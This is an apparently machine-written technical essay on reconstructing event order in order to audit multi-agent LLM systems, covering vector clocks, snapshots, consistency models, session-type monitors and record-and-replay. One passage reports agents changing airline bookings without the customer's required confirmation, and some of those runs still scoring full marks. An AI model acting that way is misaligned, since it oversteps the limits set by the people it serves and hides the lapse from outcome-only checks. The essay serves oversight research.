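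A complete order also doesn't show which events influenced others. If *b*₃ comes directly after *a*₃ in the log, B may have been responding to *a*₃ or may not have known about it. An auditor also needs a log of messages or reads to determine which happened.

The differences grow quickly with the number of events. Two agents with ten events each and no recorded interaction have 184,756 possible orders, though only 121 global states. With a shared log, there is still only one order, with 21 states. However, every event has to go through the log, and developers of conventional software have long experience with the overhead of such recording.

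### Vector clocks

A system of messages can record happened-before as it runs. In a vector clock, each agent keeps a list with one counter for every agent, and all counters start at zero. *The Computer System Trail* (2026), a textbook, gives these rules for agent *i* with the list *V*:

- For a local event, agent *i* increases its own counter: *V*[*i*] = *V*[*i*] + 1.
- To send a message, it does the same and attaches the whole list to the message.
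- When it receives a message with the list *V*ₘ, it increases its own counter and sets each other counter to the larger of the two values: *V*[*j*] = max(*V*[*j*], *V*ₘ[*j*]) for every *j* ≠ *i*.

In the example with the asynchronous message, A's events get the lists (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). B's first event gets (0, 1). At *b*₂, B receives the list (2, 0) and ends up with (2, 2), and its last event gets (2, 3). One event happened before another exactly when their lists differ and no number in the first event's list is larger than the corresponding number in the second's. So *a*₂, with (2, 0), happened before *b*₃, with (2, 3). The events *a*₃ and *b*₃ have the lists (3, 0) and (2, 3). Each list has one larger number, so the events are concurrent.

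Lamport's original clocks keep a single counter for each agent and attach one number to each message, which requires less data but loses this information. Sorting the events by these numbers gives a complete order that never puts an effect before its cause. In the example, sorting would pick one of the ten possible orders, and nobody could tell from the numbers whether two neighbouring events were causally related.

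The distinction matters for deciding who was at fault. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a Committer, an agent that merges a change into a program once a TestRunner agent reports that the tests have passed. The Committer receives this report. A later test then fails, but the Committer merges the change before the message about the failure arrives. In a log ordered by when messages were sent, the failure comes before the merge, so the Committer appears to have ignored it. The vector clocks show that the failure was not in the Committer's past when it merged the change, so the Committer followed its rule but had outdated information.

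Bollig's system evaluates such rules during the run. Each message carries the sender's vector clock and selected facts about other agents' latest known states. In the merge example, this data came to about 1.2 kilobytes per message. A computer-checked proof shows that the monitor correctly determines what an agent could have known. The rules also seem easy enough for current models to write. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used them to write two kinds of workflow, three times each, and all six final versions gave the expected results, although one needed corrections first.

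Vector clocks cover only the interactions that carry them. If one agent influences another through a package cache, the counters don't change. The lists also have one entry per agent, so they have to grow when a system creates new agents during a run.

### Snapshots of a running system

An auditor may want to know the state of the whole system at some point in a run. Copying each agent's state in turn can produce a combination that never occurred. Suppose A has a budget of 100 credits and B has none. The auditor copies A's state, A then sends 40 credits to B, and the auditor copies B's state after they arrive. The copies show 100 and 40 credits, or 140 in total. In the terms of the counting example, this state is inconsistent because it includes the receipt of a message but not its sending.

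Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, solved this problem without stopping the system. Their method uses markers, which are special messages that travel through the same channels as the others. Kshemkalyani and Singhal (2008), in *Global State and Snapshot Recording Algorithms*, set out the rules, which work as follows if each channel delivers messages in the order of sending:

1. Any process can start. It records its own state and sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else.
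2. A process that receives its first marker records its own state, records the channel that the marker came through as empty, and sends markers on all its outgoing channels.
3. For each of its other incoming channels, it records the messages that arrive after it has recorded its own state and before the marker on that channel.
4. The snapshot is complete when every process has received a marker on every incoming channel.

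Suppose B starts by recording 0 credits and sending a marker to A. Before the marker arrives, A sends 40 credits. A then receives the marker, records its remaining 60 credits and sends a marker back. The 40 credits reach B before this marker, so B records them as in transit. The total is 0 + 60 + 40 = 100.

The system may never have been in exactly the recorded state, but at least one order of events that fits the record includes that state. This is enough to detect stable properties, which remain true once they become true. Chandy and Lamport's examples include termination and deadlock. If the snapshot shows a deadlock, the system is still in deadlock, but if it shows two agents editing the same file, the auditor can conclude only that they could have been doing so at the same time.

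Mailboxes of the kind Agha described don't meet the requirement that messages arrive in order, so a marker could overtake an earlier message. A shared store on one server is easier to copy at a single moment. But each agent's context also holds instructions, earlier messages and half-finished work, so a copy of the store isn't a snapshot of the whole system.

### What reads and writes show about order

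Under shared state, the order of events also depends on the memory consistency model, which specifies when one agent's writes become visible to the others. The most intuitive model, sequential consistency, requires the results to be the same as if all reads and writes had happened one at a time, with each agent's operations in their original order.

Suppose two agents want to avoid editing a report at the same time. Each writes "editing" to its own flag, then reads the other's flag, and starts editing only if that flag is empty. These four operations can be interleaved in six ways. In all six, the agent that reads last finds the other's flag set, because both writes have already happened. Under sequential consistency, therefore, the agents never both start editing.

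Many processors follow weaker models because these allow them to run faster. Under total store order, a processor can briefly hold its own writes in a buffer before others see them. Both agents could then set their flags, find the other flag still empty and start to edit. Release consistency is weaker still and guarantees order only around special operations, such as taking and releasing a lock. Agents that work in separate copies of a folder and occasionally synchronise them have similarly weak guarantees. In such a system, there may be no single sequence of reads and writes that explains what every agent saw, and an auditor who looks for one will be misled.

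Yu, Ni and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that nobody had formally defined consistency for memory that several agents share (*Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*). Khan published such definitions in June 2026 (*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*), and the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes them as the first formal hierarchy for systems of language-model agents. Khan treats an agent's step as a read, a long period of generating text, and a write. The long middle period distinguishes agents from most database programs, because the data can change during it.

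Four things can go wrong in this model. An agent can save work based on outdated data, as in the earlier Django example. A tool that an agent planned to use can disappear before it does. An agent can build on another's output that is later withdrawn, and tool calls can take effect in a different order from the one in which they were made. Khan defines five levels of consistency, from no protection to protection from all four problems. Computer-checked proofs show that his detectors find exactly the problems he defined, assuming that a model always gives the same output for the same input. Without that assumption, the detectors are only a rough screen.

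The detectors work because Khan's log records what each agent read and when. In the revenue example, a list of writes alone would show that the Collector's 4.2 million (version 1) came before the Checker's 2.4 million (version 2), but not which of them the Writer had read, if either. An added entry saying that the Writer read the figure, without the version or time, would show that it had read at least one version, but not which.

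An auditor can learn much more from a line that includes the version number. If the line shows that the Writer read version 1 from a sequentially consistent store, the auditor knows that the read came after the Collector's write and before the Checker's. Recording only the value is less reliable, because two versions can have the same value.

Version numbers are enough to order the changes to a single document. *Token Coherence* (2026), which applies processor-cache methods to groups of agents, notes that several documents may require vector clocks if changes to one depend on another. For example, version 5 of a summary might depend on version 2 of a figure, and neither version number alone shows this.

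### Checking a rule on global states

Many rules concern several agents at once, such as a ban on two agents having edit access to a file at the same time. Suppose that in the counting example A has edit access between *a*₁ and *a*₂, and B has it between *b*₂ and *b*₃. The agents break the rule only in the state (1, 2). With no recorded interaction, 9 of the 20 orders pass through this state, so the auditor can neither confirm nor rule out a violation. If A sends a message at *a*₂ that B receives at *b*₂, the state is impossible, and the auditor can conclude from the record that the agents followed the rule. With a shared log, the auditor can look up whether the state occurred.

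Checking whether any possible state breaks a rule can be very hard. Chase and Garg (1995), in *On Techniques and their Limitations for the Global Predicate Detection Problem*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The difficulty comes mainly from the number of agents. Two agents with 100 events each have at most 101² = 10,201 global states, which a computer can check one by one. Ten such agents have up to 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰.

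Many useful rules are easier to check. Chase and Garg identified a class they called linear conditions. If a linear condition is false in some state, at least one agent must take another step before the condition can become true. A checking algorithm can therefore move that agent forward without skipping a state where the condition holds.

A condition that consists of separate facts about each agent, such as "A has access and B has access", is linear. In the example with the message, the algorithm starts at (0, 0) and moves A forward to 1, where A has access, and then B forward to 2, where B has access. But (1, 2) is inconsistent, because B has received a message that A hasn't yet sent. So the algorithm moves A to 2, where A no longer has access, and then to 3, where A's events end. It returns that the condition never held. The algorithm never moves an agent backwards, so the number of moves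 is at most the total number of events.

Small changes to a rule can make checking it hard again. *On Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Computations* shows that the problem is still NP-complete for conditions that require at least one alternative from each of several groups, even if no agent appears in more than one group. For example, a condition might require that A or B has access, and C or D has access, and so on for further pairs. An auditor could check every combination separately, but 30 pairs produce over a billion combinations. Kashyap and Garg show in *Intractability Results in Predicate Detection* that even determining whether a rule belongs to one of the easy classes can be NP-hard.

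A shared log avoids the problem, since six events leave only seven states to check, and *n* events leave *n* + 1. But checking the log covers only the order that occurred. If the agents avoided a conflict by luck, the log contains no violation. A record of what each event depended on can show that different timing would have caused a violation.

### Session types as rules for channels

Rules about the order of messages are often easier to check than rules about global states. Session types describe what may pass through a channel and in what order. For example, a buyer sends an order, the seller replies with a price, and the buyer then accepts or declines. For conversations among several participants, the developer writes one global description and derives from it a local one for each participant, a step called projection.

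Compilers can check a conventional program against its session type before it runs. They can't do this for a language model, but a monitor can check each message against the type during the run. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (2026) does this for a protocol that controls drones. Its monitor sits at the network boundary and doesn't need access to the internals of the drone or the ground station. The rules also cover the values in messages. For example, when a ground station announces a list of mission points, the count it gives must be at least 1 and less than the size of the drone's buffer.

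*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) applies the idea to a language-model agent and its tools. The developer defines a set of states and the tools available in each. The program around the model offers it only the tools for the current state and rejects any other call before the tool runs. A refund agent, for instance, has to verify the customer's identity and propose an amount, and only a human can then approve the refund. Concordat rejects a faster version of this agent that skips these steps. The check is a form of trace refinement, in which the new agent's traces, with its additional steps removed, must be traces that the original allows.

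Sikaroudi tested Concordat on 50 airline tasks in which an agent must get an explicit "yes" from the customer before it changes a booking. The simulated customers at first refused to confirm and told the agent to just do it. The standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 of the 50 tasks with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. With Concordat, the agent made none, and task success did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

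The zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the same keyword test for "yes" both controlled the tools and counted the violations. The standard agent's failures are more informative for auditing. In the first set of runs with Haiku, 8 of the 13 tasks with unconfirmed changes still got full marks from the benchmark because the final bookings were correct. Someone who checked only the final database would have missed the unconfirmed changes, but they are clear from the sequence of messages and tool calls.

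Concordat covers one agent at a time, but ZipperGen, a language by Bollig and colleagues that is related to session types, covers several. The developer writes a single workflow, and ZipperGen turns it into a separate program for each agent. Each decision in the workflow belongs to one agent, and ZipperGen adds messages that tell the other agents about it when they need to know. In the earlier example, the Planner tells the Orchestrator that a review will take place, so the Orchestrator waits for the critique even if the Executor's result arrives first.

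Bollig and colleagues proved that the resulting programs cannot deadlock, and checked the proofs by computer. The guarantee also holds for workflows that a language model writes during a run. If the workflow requires human approval before an action, the separate programs preserve that order. The agents' answers can still be wrong, because the proofs assume only that each model call returns a value of the correct type.

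An auditor can use a session type as a list of what the log should contain, and look for messages that are missing or out of place. This also works for a shared store if a server handles every read and write, because each request is then a message.

### Threads, mailboxes and determinism

Besides interpreting a given record, one can design a system so that fewer orders of events are possible. Lee (2006) made a well-known case for this in *The Problem with Threads*. Threads are sequential processes that share memory, and Lee argued that they discard the properties that make ordinary programs understandable.

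His argument starts with a program that runs alone. Each state *b* of the machine determines the next instruction, and therefore the next state:

*b*ₙ₊₁ = *p*(*c*(*b*ₙ))(*b*ₙ)

Here *c* picks the position in the program *p*, and the instruction at that position changes the state. Two such programs are equivalent if they always produce the same result from the same start. With two threads, either program can supply the next instruction at every step:

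*b*ₙ₊₁ = *p*ᵢ(*c*(*b*ₙ))(*b*ₙ), where *i* is 1 or 2

Checking whether two versions of a threaded program are equivalent requires considering every interleaving. Replacing one thread's program with another that is equivalent when run alone can change the result, because another thread may interfere halfway through. Locks rule out some interleavings, but Lee doubted that this is enough to make a program's behavior orderly.

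He also described a case from his own group, which wrote a core part of the modeling software Ptolemy II with threads and locks. Concurrency experts reviewed the code, and the group's tests exercised every line. The code ran for four years without any observed problem, then deadlocked in April 2004. One case can't show how common such bugs are, but this one shows that a bug can go unnoticed for years despite good tests and heavy use.

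Lee preferred designs that are deterministic by default, in which developers add nondeterminism only where they want it. One is synchronous exchange, as in CSP. Another is the Kahn process network, in which processes send messages through queues. A process that reads from an empty queue has to wait, and it can't check several queues and take whichever message comes first, so the timing of the messages never affects the data that the processes compute.

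This differs from a mailbox, where messages from all senders enter one queue in the order they arrive. Lee warned that popular message-passing packages can also be nondeterministic in ways their users don't expect. Lohstroh and Lee (2019) argued in *Deterministic Actors* that actors are more disciplined than threads but can still behave in unintended ways, which makes them harder to test. Replacing a shared file with mailboxes therefore removes races on the file but leaves races between messages. In the revenue example, the Collector's message arrived after the correction, and the Writer published the wrong figure.

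Their alternative is the reactor, a kind of actor that handles messages in an order determined by their logical times. *Agentic Driving Coach* (Prahlad, Fan and Kim, 2026) uses reactors for a system in which an AI agent coaches a human driver, and finds that practical obstacles to determinism remain. Because language models aren't deterministic, a deterministic network of agents can still produce different results from the same inputs. But it reduces the information an auditor needs. With a log of the external inputs and each model's outputs, the auditor could work out every message in a Kahn network without knowing when anything arrived.

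Lee's argument is about what a program might do, so it is weaker when an auditor wants to know what the program did. If a shared store logs every access in order, a run can be easy to audit afterward even if nobody could have predicted it. Determinism matters more when the auditor asks whether the same failure could happen again.

### When the order doesn't matter

Sometimes an auditor doesn't need the order to explain the result. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, describe a theorem that identifies these cases. CALM stands for "consistency as logical monotonicity". A program *P* is monotonic if more input can only add to its output:

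if *S* ⊆ *T*, then *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*)

The theorem states that a program has a consistent distributed version that needs no coordination if and only if the program is monotonic. Here, consistent means that the outcome is the same whatever order the messages arrive in. Coordination means that machines wait for each other, for example with a lock or a vote, to make sure they aren't missing anything.

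Hellerstein and Alvaro compare two similar tasks. To detect a deadlock, machines exchange information about which process is waiting for which, and look for a cycle. Further information can't remove a cycle, so a machine can report one as soon as it finds it. To clear unused objects from memory, machines look for objects that nothing refers to. A machine that is missing information about a reference might delete an object that another machine still needs, so it first has to be sure that it has all the information about references.

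The same distinction applies to agents. If several agents search a program for bugs and add each one to a list, the order of their reports doesn't affect which bugs end up on the list. But if an agent approves the program when the list is empty, its decision depends on whether it checks before or after the first report.

The original proof covered only certain database queries. In *Complete CALM*, Hellerstein (2026) extends the theorem to systems that may choose between several permitted outputs, and specifies exactly when they need coordination. In one of his examples, three people vote for *a* or *b*. After two votes for *a*, a program can announce the winner, because the last vote can't change it. After one vote for each, it can report that there is no majority yet, but it can't treat this as final without closing the vote, which is an irrevocable decision that rules out other outcomes.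 Hellerstein calls such a decision a commitment, and coordination exists to enforce commitments.

The blog post *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (2026) applies CALM informally to a group of language-model agents that planned trips with a shared notebook. The agents could add entries to the notebook but not change them, and the post argues that this is why they needed no locks. With the notebook and an agent that directed the discussion, 25% of the plans met all requirements, compared with 7.5% for a single agent.

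However, an append-only notebook does not by itself make the whole system monotonic. If two agents each find no hotel booking in the notebook and each add one, there are two bookings, although nobody deleted anything. Language models also write different text depending on what they have read, so an early entry can change what all later entries say. The order is irrelevant only for entries that the agents would have added regardless of what they had read.

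An auditor therefore most needs a record of what the agent had read when the agent's decision depended on something being absent. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a similar solution for online shopping carts, where a checkout request may reach a server before some of the customer's earlier changes. The browser sends a list of those changes with the checkout request, and the server waits until it has processed them all. An agent that books a hotel could similarly save the number of the last notebook entry it had read, which would show whether the other booking was already there.

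## Conventional software: the cost of recording, and where the bugs are

Vector clocks, shared logs and read records help an auditor work out what happened, but they take time and storage while the system runs. Programmers have measured this overhead since the 1980s, mainly for debugging. A bug in a parallel program may appear in one run and not in the next, so to study it, a programmer needs a way to repeat the run in which it appeared. This is usually called record and replay. An auditor could also use it to examine details that nobody thought to log during the original run.

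### Recording the order of accesses

*Debugging Parallel Programs with Instant Replay* (LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey, 1987) describes a program that searched for a knight's tour, a path on which a chess knight visits every square once. Three successive runs on 16 processors took 18, 38 and 52 seconds and found three different tours. Adding print statements to such a program can change its timing, and with it the behavior the programmer wanted to observe.

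Some earlier systems saved the contents of every message, which can require a lot of storage. LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey saved only the order of interactions. A deterministic process that gets the same inputs in the same order produces the same outputs, which become the inputs of other processes. A replay that follows the saved order can therefore recompute all the data.

Their system, Instant Replay, treats every interaction as a read or write of a shared object, which can be a mailbox. Each object has a version number that increases by 1 with every write. During the original run, a process that reads an object records the version it read. A process that writes to an object records the version it is replacing and how many times that version was read.

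During the replay, a reader waits until the object reaches the recorded version. A writer waits for both the recorded version and the recorded number of reads. In the revenue example, suppose the Writer originally read version 1 of the figure, the uncorrected 4.2 million. In the replay, the Checker can't create version 2 until the Writer has read version 1, so the Writer makes the same mistake every time.

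LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey tested the cost on a computer with 128 processors. Their program solved linear equations, and its processes sent each other rows of a matrix. The first version of the recorder slowed the program severely on more than eight processors, and an improved version still roughly tripled the run time on 64. Much of the cost came from polling. Each process kept checking a large number of buffers for new messages, and the recorder logged every check. Once it logged only the checks that found a message, the overhead fell below 1%. (LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey later came to doubt some of the data for the slower version, and believed that the true difference was smaller.)

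The log was also small. For a larger matrix on 64 processors, it took up 400 kilobytes, whereas logging the contents of all the messages would have taken more than 150 megabytes.

These results apply to both designs, since Instant Replay handles messages and shared memory in the same way. But every access to a shared object has to go through the recorder's routines, or the log will be incomplete. Replay also requires rerunning the whole program with the same external inputs, and the program's processes have to be deterministic.

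### Recording only the races

A recorder can log even less by leaving out interactions that could only have happened in one order. Netzer and Miller proved in *Optimal Tracing and Replay for Debugging Message-Passing Parallel Programs* that a recorder needs to log only messages that race. Two messages race if they could be in transit at once and either could arrive first at the same receive operation.

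Their recorder checks each message on arrival. It finds the previous receive operation in the same process that could have accepted this message. If that operation happened before, in Lamport's sense, the sending of the new message, the new message could not have arrived any earlier and there is no race. Otherwise the recorder logs the message. It compares the two events using vector clocks attached to the messages.

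Suppose the Writer has a mailbox and receives 4.2 million from the Collector, then 2.4 million from the Checker. The Checker sends its correction without waiting for the Writer, so the two messages race and the recorder logs the second. If the Checker instead sends corrections only when the Writer asks for them, and the Writer asks only after receiving the first figure, the messages do not race and the recorder has nothing to log.

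Netzer and Miller compared this method with logging the order of every message in six programs:

| Program | Messages sent | Messages logged | Extra run time, logging all | Extra run time, logging races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant of a matrix | 4,713 | 63 | 568% | 8% |
| Intersections of line segments | 31 | 0 | 0.3% | 8% |
| Differential equation on a grid | 10,210 | 1,392 | 28% | 14% |
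| Matrix multiplication | 1,120 | 0 | 15% | 0.1% |
| System of linear equations | 9,424 | 332 | 561% | 14% |
| Cache simulation | 1,791 | 412 | Not reported | Not reported |

By these counts, the recorder logged between 0% and 23% of the messages, though Netzer and Miller put the highest share at 19%. In five of the six programs, the log was the smallest that would allow a replay. For the cache simulation, it was at most 46% larger than necessary.

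Logging every message was very slow in two of the programs because they sent messages so often that writing the log became a bottleneck. The line-segment program sent only 31 messages, and logging them all added less overhead than maintaining the vector clocks. Teams of AI agents are more like this program, since each agent usually spends seconds or minutes on a step between messages.

Netzer (1993), in *Optimal Tracing and Replay for Debugging Shared-Memory Parallel Programs*, applied the same idea to shared memory and usually had to log only 0.01% to 2% of accesses. But programs access memory much more often than they send messages, so these low percentages don't mean that shared memory takes less recording. If a program makes 100 million shared accesses per second, 0.01% is still 10,000 log entries per second. The percentages also exclude the work of detecting races while the program runs.

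A log that is as small as possible is a poor audit log. In the matrix multiplication, the processes exchanged 1,120 messages, all of which may have influenced their receivers, but the log was empty. An auditor can recover the missing information only by running the program again.

### Running one thread at a time

*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a recorder that began at Mozilla as a tool for debugging Firefox. rr draws a boundary around a group of processes and records what crosses it, mainly the results of requests to the operating system. If a program reads a file, for example, rr saves the data the program received. During the replay, rr copies the saved data into the program's memory instead of opening the file again.

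Inside the boundary, threads share memory, and threads on different processor cores can race. rr avoids recording these races by running only one thread at a time. It then needs to record only the points where it switched threads. It identifies each point by the number of conditional branches the program has executed and the contents of the processor's registers.

On four of the five test workloads, recording increased the run time by a factor of 1.49 to 1.79. The fifth, a software build that normally ran up to eight jobs in parallel, took 7.85 times as long. Confining the build to one core without recording made it take 3.36 times as long, so part of the slowdown came from the loss of parallelism. Storage was less of a problem. The compressed logs grew by 0.08 to 19 megabytes per second, not counting copies of files, which take up almost no space on some file systems.

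Memory shared with a process outside the boundary is harder to handle, because that process can change the data at any moment without rr detecting it. Firefox and similar programs normally share memory with the programs that manage sound and the display. To make them recordable, rr turns this sharing off and has them pass messages through sockets instead.

According to an earlier paper on the same tool, *Lightweight User-Space Record And Replay* (2016), recording several processes in parallel seemed feasible if they shared no memory. If they shared memory with possible races, the paper says, keeping the overhead low without hardware support would probably be very difficult. O'Callahan (2017), in *A Couple Of Papers About Commodity Multicore Record And Replay*, called this a "holy-grail research problem".

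Zhou, Xiao and Zhang explain why recording a shared-memory program is so hard. A recorder can save which write each read got its value from, but this slows the program down a lot. Or it can save less and search afterwards for a possible order of reads and writes, but the search can take exponential time. Their system, Stride, saves partial information about each read and finds an equivalent order in polynomial time. However, it assumes sequential consistency, which many processors don't provide.

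These results are the clearest evidence from conventional software that message passing is easier to record. They concern memory that threads access directly, millions of times per second or more, with no server in between. A shared store for AI agents can have a server that handles and logs every request, which removes most of the difficulty. An open folder is closer to the hard case, although agents use it far less often than threads use memory.

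### Recording only the channels

If a program communicates mainly by messages, a log of its channels might be enough to replay it. Navarro Leija and Jeffrey (2019), in *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures*, tried this on Servo, a web browser whose many threads communicate through channels. Its developers had a long list of tests that sometimes passed and sometimes failed for unknown reasons.

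The recorder attaches the sending thread's identifier to every message. For each operation on a channel, it logs the thread that sent the message, the channel and the result, but not the message's contents. During replay, it holds back messages that arrive early until the program reaches the point where it originally received them. Half the logs were smaller than 78.5 kilobytes.

Navarro Leija and Jeffrey took 417 tests that Servo's developers had reported as intermittent and ran each one 100 times. Only 43 gave varying results. They managed to record a successful run for 32 of these and replayed each run 100 times. In replay, some tests failed much less often, but others failed more often, and several timed out every time. The replays were also very slow. Navarro Leija and Jeffrey called the results disappointing and blamed the timeouts on bugs in their recorder.

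Because of these bugs, the experiment can't show how well a finished recorder would work. But the method has limits that better programming would not remove. It guarantees a correct replay only if the program's behavior depends only on the order of messages and the choice between channels that have messages ready. The log leaves out network traffic, timers, random numbers and locks, which can also change what a program does. Threads started by outside libraries also had no identifier, so the recorder couldn't tell two of them apart if they sent messages to the same channel.

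### Tracing an intrusion backwards

Security investigators usually can't replay a break-in, so they work from the operating system's log of which process read or wrote which file, started another process, or received data from the network. They start with something suspicious, such as an unknown program, and search backwards through the log for whatever could have influenced it.

The method goes through the log from the latest event to the earliest and builds a graph. At first, the graph contains only the suspicious item. Whenever an event could have influenced something in the graph in time to matter, the investigator adds the source of that influence. Suppose a log has these eight events, and file X turns out to be malicious:

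1. The mail program reads email 1.
2. The mail program reads email 2.
3. The mail program updates the address book.
4. The mail program reads email 3.
5. The browser loads web page 1.
6. The browser reads the address book.
7. The browser loads web page 2.
8. The browser saves file X.

Event 8 adds the browser to the graph. Events 7, 6 and 5 add web page 2, the address book and web page 1, because the browser received data from all three before it saved the file. The investigator skips event 4, because the mail program isn't in the graph yet. Event 3 adds the mail program, since it changed the address book before the browser read it, and events 2 and 1 add the first two emails. The result is this graph:

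```
email 1 ----+
            +--> mail program --> address book --+
email 2 ----+                                    |

|
web page 1 --------------------------------------+--> browser --> file X

|
web page 2 --------------------------------------+
```

The method correctly rules out email 3, which the mail program read too late to affect the address book. But four possible sources remain, and if file X came from web page 1, the other three are false leads. The browser adds one because it ran long enough to load two pages. The address book adds two because it connects the browser to everything the mail program had read before writing to the address book.

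If a process alternately reads an input and writes an output, and each output depends only on the latest input, then 100 rounds have 100 true dependencies. An auditor working only from the log would find 5,050 possible ones, because the first output could depend on one input, the second on two, and so on. Security researchers call this rapid growth in possible dependencies "dependence explosion".

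*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a simulated attack. Over 29 minutes, a user visited 11 websites and received 14 emails, one of which contained a malicious link. When the user clicked it, the browser downloaded a program that opened a back door into the computer. Tracing this program backwards through the standard Linux log produced a graph with 354 edges. The browser alone had 225 network connections, any of which could have been the program's source.

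Timestamps didn't solve the problem. The browser queued file downloads for another thread to save, so it wrote the file some time after loading the malicious page. In the meantime, 21 harmless connections were active, and the one closest in time to when the file was written was to Google.

Lee and colleagues' own system, BEEP, divides a long-running process into units. Many programs spend most of their time in a loop that waits for an event, such as a click or an incoming email, and handles it. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a unit. It also logs when one unit passes work to another through memory, as with the browser's download queue. In the small example, the unit that saved file X would connect only to web page 1.

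In the simulated attack, BEEP reduced the graph from 354 connections to 23, which still included the malicious email and website. Across three such attacks, its graphs were on average about 41 times smaller than those from the standard log. Lee and colleagues found that it slowed programs by less than 1.4% and made the logs about 12% larger. All 94 of the long-running Linux programs they examined had suitable loops.

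Message passing doesn't prevent dependence explosion. Most of the false leads in the simulated attack came through network connections, which carry messages. A shared file worsens the explosion by linking all its earlier writers to all its later readers, but a process that receives many messages and produces many outputs has the same problem on a smaller scale.

### What bug surveys show

The studies of recording don't show how often each design goes wrong. Several surveys have examined concurrency bugs, which come from the way parallel parts of a program interact.

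Lu, Park and colleagues (2008), in *Learning from Mistakes*, examined 105 such bugs in four large programs that use shared memory: MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice. Of these, 31 were deadlocks, and nearly all of the other 74 were atomicity violations or order violations. In an atomicity violation, a thread interferes with steps that the programmer expected to happen without interruption. In an order violation, two steps happen in the wrong order. Khan's example with the Django bug resembles an atomicity violation, because the database description changed after the agents read it and before they saved their work.

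Enforcing a particular order among at most four memory accesses was enough to trigger 92% of these bugs. So a few lines of a complete log could explain most of these failures, but nobody knows beforehand which lines they will be.

Programs written in the language Go allow a more direct comparison because they commonly use both channels and shared memory. In *Understanding Real-World Concurrency Bugs in Go*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied 171 bugs from six widely used programs, including Docker and Kubernetes. They distinguished blocking bugs, in which part of the program gets stuck, from non-blocking bugs, in which the program misbehaves without getting stuck.

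| Cause | Blocking bugs | Non-blocking bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | 36 | 69 |
| Message passing | 49 | 17 |

Message passing caused more than half of the blocking bugs, while shared memory caused about 80% of the non-blocking ones. These are counts, not rates, so they don't show which design is more error-prone per use. But the kinds of failure differ. When one part of a program waits for a message that never comes, somebody will usually notice that the work has stopped, whereas a race on shared data can produce a wrong result that looks normal.

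Go's built-in deadlock detector found just 2 of the 21 blocking bugs that Tu and colleagues reproduced, partly because it reports a problem only when the entire program is stuck. Go's built-in race detector found 10 of 20 non-blocking bugs.

The race detector can still be useful on a large scale. *A Study of Real-World Data Races in Golang* (Chabbi and Ramanathan, 2022) describes its use at Uber, which had 46 million lines of Go code. The detector found more than 2,000 races in six months, and developers fixed over 1,000 of them. Go's convenient channels evidently don't stop programmers from sharing memory unsafely.

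Actor programs have their own concurrency bugs, even when the actors share no memory. Torres Lopez, Marr and colleagues (2018) classified them in *A Study of Concurrency Bugs and Advanced Development Support for Actor-based Programs*. In some, actors wait for each other's messages and make no progress. In others, an actor handles messages in an order that its programmer didn't expect, as the Writer does when the old revenue figure arrives after the correction.

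Many actor programs also communicate in other ways. In *Why Do Scala Developers Mix the Actor Model with Other Concurrency Models?*, Tasharofi, Dinges and Johnson (2013) found that 80% of the publicly available Scala actor programs they examined combined actors with another model, such as threads. The reasons included weaknesses in the actor libraries and tasks for which the actor model was a poor fit. A log of actor messages would therefore have missed some of the interactions in many of these programs. Developers of agent systems may mix designs for similar reasons, for example because a large dataset is easier to put in a shared folder than to send as a message.

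All of these surveys count correctness bugs, and a design with fewer bugs isn't necessarily easier to audit, because a program can work perfectly and leave no record. The bug counts are more useful for deciding what to log. In a message-passing system, an auditor often needs to know which agents were waiting for which others. In a shared-state system, the auditor often needs to know which version of the state each agent had read.

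### What carries over to AI agents

Recording overhead is a much smaller problem for AI agents than for conventional programs. Suppose 1,000 agents each take a step every five seconds, and each step adds 4 kilobytes of text to an agent's context. Saving all this text would take 800 kilobytes per second, or about 69 gigabytes per day. That is well within the range of rr's logs of programs on a single laptop. Large files and images would add to the total, but developers generally don't need to log only the races or leave out message contents. Privacy may be a better reason than overhead to leave something out.

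Replay is harder for agent systems. Instant Replay can discard the contents of messages because deterministic processes will produce them again, but a language model can give a different answer to the same input. The provider may also have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit. The log of an agent system therefore has to include every model output.

With these outputs, developers can use rr's approach and put the model outside the boundary. The ordinary program around the model runs again and gets the saved answer whenever it calls the model. It should also get saved results from tools, or the replay might resend emails or delete the same files again. Such a replay can show exactly what an agent received and when, but not why the model gave an answer or what it would have answered to a different input.

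To test whether a particular item, such as the Checker's correction, affected an agent's step, an auditor has to call the model again without that item. LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey suggested rerunning only some of a program's processes and using a log to supply the inputs that came from the others. An auditor can likewise rerun one agent's step using the saved replies of the other agents. But if the agent then sends a different message than it did originally, those replies no longer fit, and the other agents have to run again too.

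Dependence explosion carries over to agents almost completely, but BEEP's solution works less well for them. An agent also runs in a loop, but its iterations aren't independent, because the text from earlier steps usually stays in the model's context. An email that an agent read an hour ago can still affect what it writes now. Developers can limit this by giving each task to a new agent with an empty context, which creates units much like BEEP's. The separation fails if the new agent starts by reading a shared notepad of notes from all the earlier tasks.

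## Experiments: language-model agents working through shared state

A mediation point, such as Khan's server, can check each edit agents make to a shared notepad before accepting it, and record who made it. Experiments from 2026 tested such checks on shared stores, and others tested similar checks on messages.

### Open stores

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes how developers came to use shared stores. Early teams of language models kept separate memories and sent each other messages, which duplicated work and added heavy communication overhead. Developers then introduced central stores such as blackboards, shared documents and searchable databases. These brought new problems, including clutter, agents competing to write to the same place, and a lack of rules about who may read or write what.

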